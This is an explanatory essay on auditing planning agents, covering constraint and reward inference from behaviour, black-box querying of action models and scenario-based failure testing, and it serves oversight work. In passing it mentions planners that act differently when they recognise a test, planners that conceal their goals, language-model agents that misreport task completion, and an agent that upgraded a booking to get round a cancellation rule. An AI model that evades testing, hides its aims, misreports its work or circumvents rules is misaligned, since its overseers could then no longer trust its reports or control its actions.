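Suppose a delivery planner never drives through a certain school zone when there is a way around it. Its instructions may ban the zone absolutely, or they may only penalize each crossing by w, in which case the planner goes around whenever the detour adds a penalty smaller than w.

| Extra cost of the detour | Absolute ban | Price of $12 | Price of $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | Goes around | Goes around | Goes around |
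| $9 | Goes around | Goes around | Drives through |
| $15 | Goes around | Drives through | Drives through |

An auditor who has seen only the $3 and $9 detours can rule out the $5 price but can't distinguish the ban from the $12 price, because both fit the record. If the planner goes around at every detour up to D, the price w is at least about D. This bound is approximate because the planner may go either way when the detour costs exactly w, and the auditor may not know the costs the planner calculated. The auditor can never conclude from such a record that the ban is absolute, since a price of D + $1 would fit just as well. A single crossing is more informative. If the planner knowingly drives through to save $15, there is no absolute ban, and w lies between $9 and $15.

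Bigger detours raise the lower bound only up to a point, because the planner can also decline the delivery. If a delivery through the zone would earn $40, the planner gains at most $40 by entering, however long the detour is. If no order ever earns more than that, a $50 price on entering and a ban lead to the same behaviour on every order, so the company doesn't need to know which one its planner has. The difference would matter if someone ordered an urgent medicine worth thousands, because a planner with the $50 price might then enter the zone.

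Randomness in a planner's choices can reveal a price earlier. In a common model of an imperfect planner, the odds of choosing one route over another depend exponentially on the difference in cost. If the price of entering the zone is $12, the detour costs $9 and each dollar of difference adds one to the exponent, the planner enters with probability 1/(1 + e³), or about 4.7%. The chance that it never enters is 38% over 20 trips but less than 1% over 100. A planner that chooses randomly only among permitted routes would never enter. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove more generally, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, that with unlimited data, the behaviour of a planner that errs in this particular way is consistent with fewer possible aims than the behaviour of a perfect one.

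Engineers often deliberately replace a ban with a penalty. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a planner with a cost limit acts like one without a limit that incurs a penalty λ per unit of cost, if λ has the right value. But the right value depends on the environment. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared learning a penalty from demonstrations with learning the constraint itself. The penalty took less data to learn, but it could fail to keep behaviour safe in a new environment. Transferring the constraint largely avoided this problem. A penalty such as the $12 price fails in this way when roadworks raise the cost of the detour from $9 to $15.

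### Inferring constraints from what a planner avoids

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this kind of reasoning into an algorithm. It takes as given a model of the environment and a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each state. It also assumes that the planner takes a permitted route ξ with probability proportional to e^R(ξ), where R(ξ) is the route's total reward. If C is a set of bans and Z(C) is the sum of e^R over all routes that C permits, the probability of N observed routes is

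P(ξ₁, …, ξ_N | C) = e^(R(ξ₁) + … + R(ξ_N)) / Z(C)^N

The observed routes fix the numerator, so the best explanation is the C that makes Z(C) smallest without forbidding anything the planner did. The algorithm therefore looks for a ban on routes that the planner never took but probably would have taken without the ban.

Suppose a planner has three routes: through the zone with a reward of −2, around it with −3, and along a long road with −5. Without any ban, it should go through the zone on 71% of trips. If it goes around the zone on all ten recorded trips, assuming a ban on the zone makes that record about 200,000 times more probable. Assuming a ban on the long road as well makes it only 3.6 times more probable again. The record doesn't distinguish a ban on the zone from a large penalty, because subtracting 10 from the zone's reward would make the ten trips only about 0.1% less probable than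 a ban would.

The long road shows why the algorithm needs a stopping rule. Each added ban on something the planner did not do improves the fit a little, so without a rule the best explanation forbids everything the planner did not do. Scobee and Sastry add one ban at a time and stop when the improvement becomes small. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) counters the same tendency by using demonstrations of several tasks. A kitchen robot that clears the table and makes sandwiches does more different things than one that only clears the table, so fewer harmless actions look forbidden.

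Behaviour can't reveal a constraint that the planner would never have broken anyway. Scobee and Sastry tested their algorithm on 100 simulated journeys from the bottom left to the bottom right of a 9-by-9 grid. The algorithm found several of the true constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because a traveller heading right would hardly ever make that move. Similarly, an airline agent with a $1,000 daily refund limit behaves the same as an agent without one as long as each day's claims total no more than $1,000.

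They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They first estimated the reward function from walks through the empty room, so any inferred constraint was a change from that baseline. The algorithm detected the obstacle but also marked three squares that were free. An auditor could use a similar comparison to look for constraints that appeared when a supplier updated its model. But the algorithm cannot learn a rule if even one demonstration breaks it, so it can miss rules that an agent follows most of the time. It also does not distinguish what an agent may not do from what it cannot do. In one of Scobee and Sastry's examples, a legal speed limit and the limits of a car's engine both count as constraints. A delivery van might likewise avoid the school zone because it is too tall for a bridge there.

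Other methods look for better routes that the planner passed up. Chou, Berenson and Ozay's *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) generates routes that score better than the demonstrated one and treats them as unsafe, since otherwise the demonstrator would have taken one. Zhang, Chou and Chiu's *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) does this without a given model of how the system moves. It learns one from safe demonstrations, makes small random changes to the demonstrated controls, and simulates the results. If a changed route would earn a higher reward, the method treats it as breaking the unknown constraint.

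In four simulated mazes, the researchers scored each inferred forbidden region by dividing the area it shared with the true region by the total area the two covered. Their method averaged 0.707, compared with 0.425 for the best earlier method, which also had access to possibly unsafe runs. For every method, they counted the most suspicious 15% of the map as forbidden, so the scores mostly reflect how well the methods locate a region rather than estimate its size.

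Inferring constraints from behaviour is valid if the planner always finds the best permitted route and the observer knows the reward. A planner that overlooked a better route looks as if something barred it from taking that route. According to *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), different combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations, so constraint inference methods generally assume that the reward is known. A company may have written the reward function for its delivery scheduler, but someone would have to infer a language model's.

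### Why behaviour does not determine aims

The argument that behaviour alone cannot reveal a planner's aim has five premises:

1. From behaviour, an observer can learn at most the planner's policy, meaning what it does in every situation.
2. The policy results from an aim and a method of choosing actions in the light of that aim.
3. Even if the method is known to be perfect, many aims lead to the same policy.
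4. If the method is unknown, any aim at all could have led to it.
5. A preference for simple explanations does not pick out the true combination.

The first two premises mostly set up the problem. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, established the third by working out every reward function for which a given policy is optimal. Let P₁ contain the probabilities of moving between states under the observed actions, and Pₐ the same under an alternative action a. Let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight of the next step relative to the present one. If R lists the reward of each state, the policy is optimal exactly when, for every alternative a,

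(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The term (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the long-run value of each state if the planner keeps acting as observed. The condition requires that no single departure from the policy leads, on average, to more valuable states.

Suppose a van can drive to depot A or depot B at each step and always drives to B. The condition then reduces to R(B) ≥ R(A). The van's behaviour fits rewards of 1 at B and 0 at A, but also 100 and 0, or −4 and −5. It also fits 7 at both, which would make neither depot better. Ng and Russell therefore added a preference for rewards under which departing from the policy loses more. This preference selects an answer, but the van's behaviour is no evidence for that answer over the others that fit.

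The last two premises come from *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), which writes a policy as π = p(R), where p is the method that turns a reward function R into a policy. For any policy π and any reward function R, some p satisfies this equation, such as the p that ignores R and always outputs π. An observer who makes no assumptions about p therefore learns nothing about R from the policy. The van that always drives to B might be pursuing B competently, or pursuing A so badly that it always chooses the wrong road.

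The second explanation seems absurd, and one would expect a preference for simplicity to eliminate it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it does not. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation:

- Any pair of p and R yields the policy in one short step, by applying p to R. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
- A few extra lines of code turn the policy into a trivial pair, such as "every reward is zero, and the method is to follow this policy". Trivial pairs are therefore among the simplest.
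- Let −p be the method that does with a reward what p does with its negative. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so reversing both the aim and the method gives the same policy. The reversed pair is only slightly longer than the original.

Observing the planner in more environments does not help against the reversed pair, which acts like the original in all of them.

The argument is weaker for some planners than for others. It relies on the conjecture that the true pair is more complex than the trivial ones, and the evidence for this concerns people, whose biases take a lot of information to describe. If a delivery scheduler uses a standard shortest-route search, its engineers know p, and only the milder ambiguity in Ng and Russell's result remains. Nobody has a comparable description of how a large language model gets from aims to actions. An auditor may still reasonably dismiss the reversed explanation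 by assuming that developers do not train models to fail at everything the models aim for. This assumption comes from knowing how people build such systems, not from the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly conclude that people can read each other's preferences only because they share assumptions about what counts as rational.

### What narrows the possibilities

Observing a planner in varied environments rules out many candidate aims. If the van sometimes has to pay a toll to reach B, its choices show how much more B is worth to it than A. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove that, for planners with a known kind of randomness, observing the planner in sufficiently different environments resolves the ambiguity, as does observing it pursue the same reward with two different values of γ. This is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's result because that result doesn't assume the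 observer knows the planner's method, whereas this one does.

Another reply is that predicting what a planner will do may not require its true aim. Skalse and colleagues make this precise. Let f(R) be the data that a planner with reward R would produce, and g(R) whatever the observer wants to know. The data are sufficient if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂) for all R₁ and R₂

An observer can answer a question from the data only if all the reward functions that the data cannot distinguish give the same answer. For example, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ assigns any number to each state, never changes which policy is best, so an observer who only wants to predict the best policy can ignore the difference.

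But the answer can change when the environment does. Suppose a planner's road to a customer gets the parcel there on time in 90% of cases. Even perfect knowledge of how it values each action fixes only the average reward for taking that road, say 8. Several combinations fit:

| Reward if on time | Reward if late | Average when 10% are late | Average when 50% are late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 | 8 | 0 |
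| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 35 | 8 | 20 |

If roadworks make half the deliveries late, the combinations lead to different predictions about whether the planner will still take this road. Skalse and colleagues prove that whenever the outcome probabilities have changed, the old data may place no limit on the average reward in the new environment. The result depends on letting the reward vary with the outcome of an action. If the reward depended only on the state and the action, the combinations in the table could not arise. An auditor who knows that lateness is never an advantage can discard the last row.

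### Guessing the goal from half a plan

A planner's goal is easier to identify from a short list of candidates than from all possible aims. *Goal recognition* picks a goal from such a list using the first few actions of a plan. In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström use an ordinary planning program to calculate the minimum cost of a plan for each candidate goal, and the minimum cost of a plan for that goal that includes the observed actions. The ratio of the first to the second is 1 if the actions fit an optimal plan for that goal, and lower if they would waste effort.

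Suppose a van is heading for either a hospital or a school. The shortest plan takes 10 steps to reach the hospital and 8 to reach the school. After two turns, the shortest plan that includes those turns still takes 10 steps for the hospital but 12 for the school, so the ratios of the original length to the new one are 1 and 0.67. The method makes each goal's probability proportional to its prior probability times e^(ratio/τ), where τ sets how far the observer expects the planner to stray from efficient plans. If both goals were equally likely at first, the hospital's probability is 97% with τ = 0.1 but only 58% with τ = 1. The turns are the same in both cases, so much of the observer's confidence comes from its assumption about the planner.

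The observer also has to list the right goals. If the van is going to a warehouse near the hospital and the warehouse is not on the list, the method will confidently choose the hospital. The method also can't distinguish between goals whose best plans begin the same way. For example, an airline agent that looks up a reservation may be about to cancel it or to change the seats.

A planner can also influence the guess about its goal. Persiani and Hellström use the calculation to make robots choose actions that reveal their goals early to human colleagues, which usually makes the plan less efficient. They also cite work on plans that conceal the goal. A concealing planner would pick actions that fit several goals for as long as it could.

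### Moore's experiments on finite machines

Behaviour can identify some systems completely. In the 1956 paper *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*, the mathematician Edward Moore worked out when this is possible. Moore's machines have a finite number of internal states. The current state determines the output, and the state and input together determine the next state. The experimenter can choose inputs and see outputs but cannot look inside.

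Suppose the experimenter knows that the machine has at most n states and can restart it from the same state at will. Then a finite experiment is enough:

1. Take any two candidate machines that would respond differently to some sequence of inputs. Together they have at most 2n states.
2. Sort these states into groups that no sequence of k inputs can tell apart, starting with k = 0.
3. Each increase in k either splits at least one group or changes nothing. Once an increase changes nothing, no longer sequence will split a group either.
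4. There can be at most 2n groups, so the splitting ends by k = 2n − 1. Some sequence of at most 2n − 1 inputs therefore distinguishes the two machines.
5. An experimenter who tries every sequence of 2n − 1 inputs can thus rule out every machine that behaves differently from the real one.

Without a known limit on the number of states, no finite experiment can establish which machine is being tested. For any experiment on a machine M, another machine could count its inputs, act exactly like M until the experiment ends, and then do something else. Counting takes extra states, so a limit rules such machines out. A delivery planner that avoids the school zone on its first 10,000 trips and then drives through it would pass any test of 10,000 trips. An auditor would likewise miss the price of D + $1, because it differs from the ban only just beyond what the auditor has tried.

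Even a complete identification describes only a machine's behaviour, so two machines that respond alike to every sequence of inputs remain indistinguishable. Moore's result therefore does not help anyone distinguish a planner that pursues an aim well from one that has the opposite aim and chooses the actions that serve it worst.

The premises fit some planners much better than others:

| Premise | Delivery scheduler in a simulator | The airline's language model |
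|---|---|---|
| Known limit on the number of states | Possibly, from its code | Only an astronomically large one |
| Short, known list of inputs | Yes, if the map and order form are fixed | No, customers can write anything |
| Same state and input always give the same result | Usually | Not if the model samples its words at random |
| Tester can restart it from the same state | Yes | Yes, if the agent has no memory of earlier chats and the tester restores the database |
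| The system stays the same | Until the next update | Until the supplier's next update |

A language model that reads up to 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can receive about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different texts, so a limit based on the size of its input is correct but has no practical use. Exhaustively testing even a small machine with ten states and four possible inputs means trying 4¹⁹, or about 275 billion, sequences of the required length. Algorithms that choose each query based on earlier answers can need far fewer. A planner that acts differently when it recognises a test is still a machine in Moore's sense, but its inputs include whatever reveals the test, and the tester may not know what that is.

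The theorem is more useful for the simple software around an agent. Suppose the airline has an enforcer that blocks any cancellation not preceded by a successful check. Its code shows that it has at most four internal states for each reservation and distinguishes three kinds of event: a successful check, an attempt to cancel, and anything else. Running all 3⁷ (2,187) possible sequences of seven events then completely tests how it handles a single reservation. The auditor has to get the limit of four states from the code, since no amount of testing could establish it.

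## Questioning a planner to recover its model of its actions

Exhaustively testing even a small machine can take billions of input sequences, but an auditor needs far fewer tests if all the planner's actions follow a simple, known pattern. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2019), in *Asking the Right Questions*, assume a pattern that planning programs commonly use, in which each action requires certain facts to be true beforehand and changes certain facts. Their auditing program queries the planner about what would happen if it carried out a sequence of actions from a particular state. It uses the answers to work out the requirements and results of every action, in terms that a person has chosen.

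### One action written out

A planning model consists of predicates and actions. A predicate is a statement with blanks, such as "package p is at location l", which becomes a true or false fact once someone fills in the blanks. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the planner can carry it out, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. For a delivery planner, loading a truck might look like this:

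```
load_truck(package p, truck t, location l)
  preconditions:  at(t, l), at(p, l)
  effects:        in(p, t), not at(p, l)
```

Any fact that the effects do not mention stays as it was.

The auditor starts with the names of the actions, a list of predicates and a way to test whether each predicate holds in a given state. An action may require a fact to be true, require it to be false or ignore it, and it may make the fact true, make it false or leave it unchanged. Two of these nine combinations are redundant, because an action has no need to give a fact the value it already requires. That leaves seven options for each pairing of an action with a fact, so two actions and five facts allow 7¹⁰, or about 280 million, models.

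### A question that separates two models

A question consists of a starting state and a sequence of actions. The planner tries the sequence in a simulator, so it does not have to understand the question. The auditor then reads off how many steps worked and the state after the last successful step.

Suppose two candidate models differ only in whether loading requires the package to be at the truck's location. The auditor puts the truck at the depot and the package at the airport, then has the planner try to load the package. The model with the requirement predicts that the step fails, while the other predicts that the package ends up in the truck. If the step fails, the model without the requirement is wrong. To find out whether loading removes the package from the depot, the auditor starts with the truck and package both at the depot and looks at the final state.

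Some differences between the candidates show only after several actions, so Verma and colleagues use an ordinary planning program to find the questions. They give it a problem with two copies of every fact, one for each candidate. An action is available if either candidate permits it, and the goal is any point where the copies disagree or only one candidate permits the action. They prove that this problem has a solution exactly when some question can tell the candidates apart, and the solution is that question. In their experiments, no question needed more than three actions.

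### Filling in one slot at a time

The auditor starts with an empty model and fills in one slot at a time, rather than comparing complete models. A slot is the place of one fact in the preconditions or effects of one action, and its value can be true, false or absent. Rejecting a value for a slot rules out every complete model with that value in that slot, including models the auditor has not constructed. In the example with two actions and five facts, the auditor makes 20 three-way choices instead of searching 280 million models.

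A failed step is harder to interpret while the auditor's model is incomplete. If the auditor has not yet considered the package's location, it may ask the planner to load a package that is somewhere else. The step fails although both candidate models predicted success, so the answer eliminates neither. The auditor then looks for a state in which loading works and tests the differences between the two states one by one.

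Verma and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends, and that any model it returns makes the same predictions as the planner's true model, provided the true model has the assumed form. They tested it on ten standard planning problems, including these:

| Problem | Facts to place | Actions | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper (a robot carries balls) | 5 | 3 | 17 |
| Logistics (vehicles carry packages) | 18 | 6 | 68 |
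| Rovers (vehicles collect samples) | 82 | 9 | 370 |
| Freecell (a card game) | 100 | 10 | 535 |

The method also recovered the correct models of two planners that reported states only as images, after 201 and 252 questions on average. The researchers wrote classifiers to recognise each predicate in these images.

The hidden models in these tests all had the form the auditor assumed, so the tests show that the search is efficient but not that other planners fit that form. The form greatly affects how many questions the auditor needs. Suppose 20 facts might affect an action, and its preconditions are a simple list, all of which must hold. Starting from one state in which the action works, the auditor can change each fact in turn and find the whole list with 20 questions. If the precondition could be any rule about those facts, the auditor would have to try 2²⁰ states, or about a million. An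 agent that skipped a check for one exact combination of fare, route and membership tier might reveal this in only one of them.

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (2026) proves that black-box tests of some cases cannot in general certify a property of all cases, even when the rule is a logical circuit of limited size.

### Asking instead of watching

An auditor who only watches a planner may mistake a coincidence for a requirement. Verma and Srivastava (2021), in *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions*, give the example of a delivery robot that has only encountered blue crates. A program that learns from the robot's past runs might infer that crates must be blue. An auditor who can choose the starting state can test this with a red crate.

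The questioning procedure provably recovers a causal model. If the model lists a fact as a precondition, changing that fact while holding the others fixed can change whether the action works. The model contains every such relationship in the planner's true model and no others. It covers the causes of an action's success and results, but not the causes of the planner's decision to take the action.

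In the experiments, a program that learned from recorded runs sometimes got close to the correct model sooner than questioning did. But its accuracy kept rising and falling, because it added preconditions that held in the recordings by chance. The comparison somewhat favoured questioning, since the recordings were random three-step runs.

Geng (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, found a similar advantage when language models asked the questions. The models identified hidden programs, formal languages and equations better when they could choose inputs than when they only received data. Passing one model's queries and results to another did not transfer all of the benefit, because part of it came from choosing the inputs.

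Verma and Srivastava also consider a more demanding question, which asks the agent which precondition failed. Two questions per action would then be enough, one where the action fails and one where it succeeds. But an agent that doesn't already know its preconditions would have to try the action in every state to answer. The auditor would also be relying on the agent's report instead of an observed result, and language-model agents often misreport even whether they have completed a task.

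### Reassessment after an update

A recovered model may be out of date once the planner changes. Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava (2022), in *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents*, use the old model to decide what to ask again. In their example, a rover could collect a rock sample with a half-charged battery, but after an update it needs a fully charged one. People who relied on the old model to plan missions would schedule samples that the rover could not collect.

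The auditor first observes a few actions of the updated planner. If the planner does something the old model rules out, it has gained an ability. A lost ability is harder to notice, because successful runs don't show what the planner can no longer do. The researchers therefore have the planner find the shortest possible plans and compare these with the shortest plans under the old model. If the plan under the old model is shorter for the same two states, the planner has lost some ability, and the first action where the plans differ is suspect. The auditor then asks only about the suspect slots.

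The table gives the average number of questions after half of the slots had changed. The observations were a single run of ten actions.

| Problem | Slots | Using the old model | Starting from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rovers | 402 | 61 | 316 |
| Termes | 134 | 27 | 115 |
| Blocksworld | 52 | 11.4 | 40 |
| Gripper | 20 | 6.5 | 15 |

The "from scratch" column counts the questions needed to match the shorter method's accuracy, which was not always 100%. When more than half the slots had changed, the shorter method still got at least 70% of them right in five of the six problems. It missed changes that did not conflict with the ten observed actions because it never asked about them. Questioning from scratch always produced a completely correct model if continued to the end.

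This could matter for R1, the rule against cancelling a reservation without a check. Suppose an update removes a safeguard that made unchecked cancellations fail. If the ten observed actions contain no cancellation, the auditor has no reason to suspect a change and will report that the safeguard is still there. The airline can avoid this with little effort if, after every update, it repeats the few questions that its most important rules depend on.

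### What the model settles about a constraint

A planning model refers only to the current state, so R1 needs a predicate that records the past. Let *checked(r)* be true once a check on reservation r has shown that none of its flights has been flown. The auditor sets up a state in which *checked(B)* is false and asks what happens if the agent cancels reservation B.

If the recovered model lists *checked(r)* as a precondition of cancelling r, then no plan in that model can break R1, including plans nobody has observed. A year of clean logs cannot establish this. If the precondition is missing, a planning program can construct a plan that breaks the rule, and the auditor can show it to the airline. The model does not show where a safeguard is, though. The precondition may exist because the booking tool refuses unchecked cancellations or because an enforcer blocks them. If it comes from the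 enforcer, it disappears when someone switches the enforcer off.

Budgets are harder to express in this format because the models contain no numbers. The rover's model instead uses separate predicates for a full and a half-full battery. For R2, the airline could similarly define a predicate that is true when the next refund would take the day's total above $1,000.

An agent may follow a rule even if the matching precondition is missing from the model. The τ-bench booking interface leaves eligibility checks to the agent, so a model of its tools would permit prohibited cancellations whether the agent was careful or careless. Because the auditor's questions dictate the actions, they do not reveal how the planner chooses among possible plans. Two delivery planners with the same trucks and roads can yield the same model even if one always drives through a school zone and the other always goes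 around it. The auditor has to observe a planner's choices to learn which plan it prefers, and even those choices may not reveal its aims.

### From actions to capabilities

The available actions can also be a poor guide to what a planner is able to achieve. In a video game, the actions are keystrokes, and a planner that always wins has the same keystrokes as one that wanders around aimlessly. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021), in *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, therefore look for capabilities, which are changes that a planner can bring about by its own methods. They proceed as follows:

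1. Give the planner random tasks and record the states it passes through.
2. Translate the states into the user's vocabulary and drop repetitions. Each remaining change is a candidate capability.
3. Replace particular objects with blanks, so that similar changes count as one capability.
4. Find the conditions and effects of each capability by eliminating candidates, as before, but ask whether the planner can get from one state to another and let it choose the route.

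In a game based on *The Legend of Zelda*, one result was that a player next to a living monster can reach a state in which the monster is dead.

For the airline, such questions could expose workarounds. In one test described earlier, an agent upgraded a reservation to business class to make it eligible for cancellation. No single tool cancels an ineligible reservation, but the agent could do so by combining tools.

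The researchers tested planners that searched for a route and planners that followed fixed rules. The rule-following planners generally required more questions, because their rules would not take them through many of the requested states. A planner's failure to reach a state therefore shows that its usual method does not lead there, although a different planner using the same keystrokes might reach it. An airline worried about what an attacker could do with its tools would also have to study the tools.

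In a study with 84 participants, those who read descriptions of the capabilities worked out how to get from one game state to another faster and more accurately than those who read descriptions of the keystrokes. The two groups chose from different sets of answers, which may explain part of the difference.

The proofs assume that the planner can move between any two states that the user's vocabulary describes in the same way. The vocabulary for the games does not record which way the player is facing, for example, so the player must always be able to turn around.

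### Actions with uncertain results

In the methods so far, an action always has the same result in the same state. Verma, Karia and Srivastava (2023), in *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings*, drop this assumption. In their example, a café robot can pick up an item if its arm is empty, its battery has charge, and robot and item are in the same place. The attempt then has one of three results:

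- With probability 0.7, the robot holds the item.
- With probability 0.2, its battery runs out.
- With probability 0.1, nothing changes.

A question now contains a policy, which specifies what to do in each state that might arise. The robot carries out the policy several times. The auditor first works out which results are possible, then estimates the probability of each from how often it occurred. The researchers prove that the estimates converge to the true values as the number of repetitions grows, if the auditor uses the right predicates and can tell the results apart.

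They tested the method on five simulated agents, including the café robot. Four of these allowed a comparison with one version of the leading alternative. On those four, the method matched the accuracy at which that version levelled off, using at most 4% as many samples. The models also stayed accurate in larger environments than the one used for learning.

Each policy ran only five times, so a result with a probability of 1% would usually not occur. Pooling attempts from many questions helps, but the method can still miss a rare result that a safety rule is meant to prevent.

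### Simulators, vocabularies and language models

The recovered model can only be as accurate as the simulator. If the airline's test system rejects cancellations of partly flown trips and the live system accepts them, the model will contain a safeguard that the live system lacks. Asking the questions on the live system would avoid this error but would cancel real reservations.

Verma and colleagues mention that a planner with a reliable internal simulator could answer the questions itself. The recovered model would then describe what the planner expects its actions to do. Comparing it with a model of their actual effects could help an auditor explain failures. For example, if the planner's model includes an automatic refund after every cancellation and the booking system's does not, the auditor has a likely explanation for missing refunds.

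The auditor's vocabulary of predicates limits what the auditor can find. Suppose cancellation works only for business-class reservations and the auditor has no predicate for cabin class. Cancelling will then sometimes work and sometimes fail in states that look the same to the auditor, so a fixed rule will look random. A predicate can also have a misleading name. If "identity confirmed" becomes true whenever a customer lookup succeeds, the model will show only that the agent needs a successful lookup, which an invented "John Doe" might provide.

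A language-model agent's tool call depends on the model agreeing to make it as well as on the tool. An auditor who runs the calls directly learns only about the tools. If the auditor instead instructs the agent to cancel reservation B and the agent refuses, the refusal looks like a failed precondition. But the agent might comply if the auditor worded the instruction differently or sent other messages first, and no list of facts about the reservation would capture that.

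*Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities* (Bramblett, Karia and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to black-box systems such as foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. Its program uses a form of tree search to design test tasks and eliminates candidate models that do not fit the results. The final model lists the system's capabilities, the conditions for each and the probability of each outcome. Such a model could record that an agent cancels without a check in 3% of attempts, whereas the original method would have to treat the action as either possible or impossible. The 3% would still apply only to the kinds of instructions and situations tested.

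## Testing a planner across many scenarios

Auditors often learn about a planner by putting it in many situations and checking what it does. A *scenario* is one such test situation, made up of a starting state, a goal and the surroundings. For a delivery planner, it might be a van at the depot, twelve parcels, a road map and the morning's traffic. The right choice of scenarios depends on what the auditor wants to know:

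| Aim | How to choose scenarios | Example of a result |
|---|---|---|
| Find a failure | Search for scenarios likely to cause one | "The planner can drive into a stopped car, and this is how" |
| Estimate how often failures occur | Draw scenarios as real use will | "The planner fails on at most 1% of trips" |
| Map where failures occur | Cover all the conditions, with more tests where results are uncertain | "The planner fails on icy hills" |

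### Searching for a failure

*Falsification* is a search for a scenario in which a system breaks a stated rule. It requires a simulator but only black-box access to the system. A robustness value, which measures how far a run stayed from a violation, often guides the search. Suppose a van must keep at least 1 metre away from cyclists. If it passes one cyclist at 1.8 metres and another at 1.3, the values are 0.8 and 0.3, so the search continues from the second scenario:

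1. Run the planner in some random scenarios and compute the robustness value of each run.
2. Slightly change the scenarios with the lowest values, for example by moving a parked car.
3. Run the planner again, and repeat until a value falls below zero or time runs out.

A search that finds no violation does not prove that none exists. For example, it may have covered only a street where the van passes every cyclist at 1.1 metres, and missed a failure at a roundabout.

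*Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues) tested a simulated car that a neural network steered along a winding track. The car had to reach the end without hitting an obstacle or leaving the track, and the search looked for positions of three obstacles that would make the car fail. The method makes small changes to earlier scenarios and, to reduce simulation time, reruns each one only from the moment when the car's sensor would first detect the change.

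The table gives the number of tests before the first failure, averaged over 20 searches. The guided methods used the car's distance from a collision instead of a full robustness value.

| Method | Short track | Medium track | Long track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random positions | 84 | 182 | 240 |
| Genetic algorithm | 96 | 193 | 211 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 59 | 123 | 156 |
| Small changes to earlier scenarios (one version) | 57 | 96 | 110 |

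On the long track, the version in the last row needed about a third as much simulation as choosing positions at random. But guidance does not always help. The genetic algorithm did no better than chance on the two shorter tracks. With only 20 searches per method, the smaller differences in the table may not be real.

The random tests can also be used to estimate the failure rate. If it takes 240 random placements on average to produce a failure, about 0.4% of placements on the long track cause one. The guided search needed only 110 tests, but that figure can't be used to estimate the failure rate because the search doesn't choose placements at random.

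Search also works on production software. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested the planner in Baidu Apollo, an open-source self-driving system, and used its code to design the tests. The code divides driving into 14 "scenes", such as following a lane or stopping at a stop sign, with 80 possible transitions between them. SafePlanner combined the 30 transitions that its simulator could handle with the behaviour of one other vehicle, such as cutting in while braking, to produce 712 starting scenarios. It then varied the other vehicle's position, manoeuvre and speed, guided by a score that combined the distance between the vehicles with how far Apollo's car strayed from the centre and direction of its lane.

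In 20,635 tests, SafePlanner found 520 hazardous behaviours, which Kim and colleagues traced by hand to 15 root causes. One involves how Apollo stops at stop signs. The planner places an imaginary wall in front of the car and removes it when the car may go on. In 48 tests, the car calculated a new route while at a stop sign. If its front had already crossed the line, the planner classified the situation as ordinary lane-following, where no code removes the wall, so the car stayed there permanently. The researchers patched four of the 15 causes, and the failures they had produced disappeared.

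The 520 hazardous behaviours make up 2.5% of the tests, but this is not Apollo's failure rate on the road, because the program kept steering the tests towards hazardous situations. The number of root causes is more informative, though it may be an undercount, because the tests exercised only 63% of the decision outcomes in the planner's code.

### Estimating how often failures occur

Suppose a planner fails in a share p of real scenarios. The chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

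(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the *rule of three*: if n independent runs contain no failure, the failure rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 300 runs without a failure, that limit is about 1%. The 95% means that a planner with a failure rate above 1% would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests, not that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 1%.

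A single failure in 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6%. If the developers then fix the fault, they can't delete the failure from the record and claim 1% again. The fix may have introduced new faults, so the new version needs its own 300 runs.

Showing that failures are rare requires many tests. To support a limit of one failure in a million trips, a planner has to complete three million trips without a failure. König, Heinzemann and colleagues note in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* that establishing a self-driving car's safety by test drives alone could take "ludicrous amounts of driving".

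The rule assumes that the auditor draws test scenarios from the same distribution the planner will face in use. Suppose a delivery planner fails on 20% of trips over icy roads and on no others. An auditor who tests it on 300 summer trips will find no failures and report an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate. That calculation is correct for summer trips, but in a winter month when 30% of trips involve ice, the planner will fail on 6% of them all.

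An auditor who knows the proportions can correct for such a mismatch. If tests on ice and on dry roads give separate failure rates, the overall rate is

(share of icy trips × failure rate on ice) + (share of dry trips × failure rate on dry roads)

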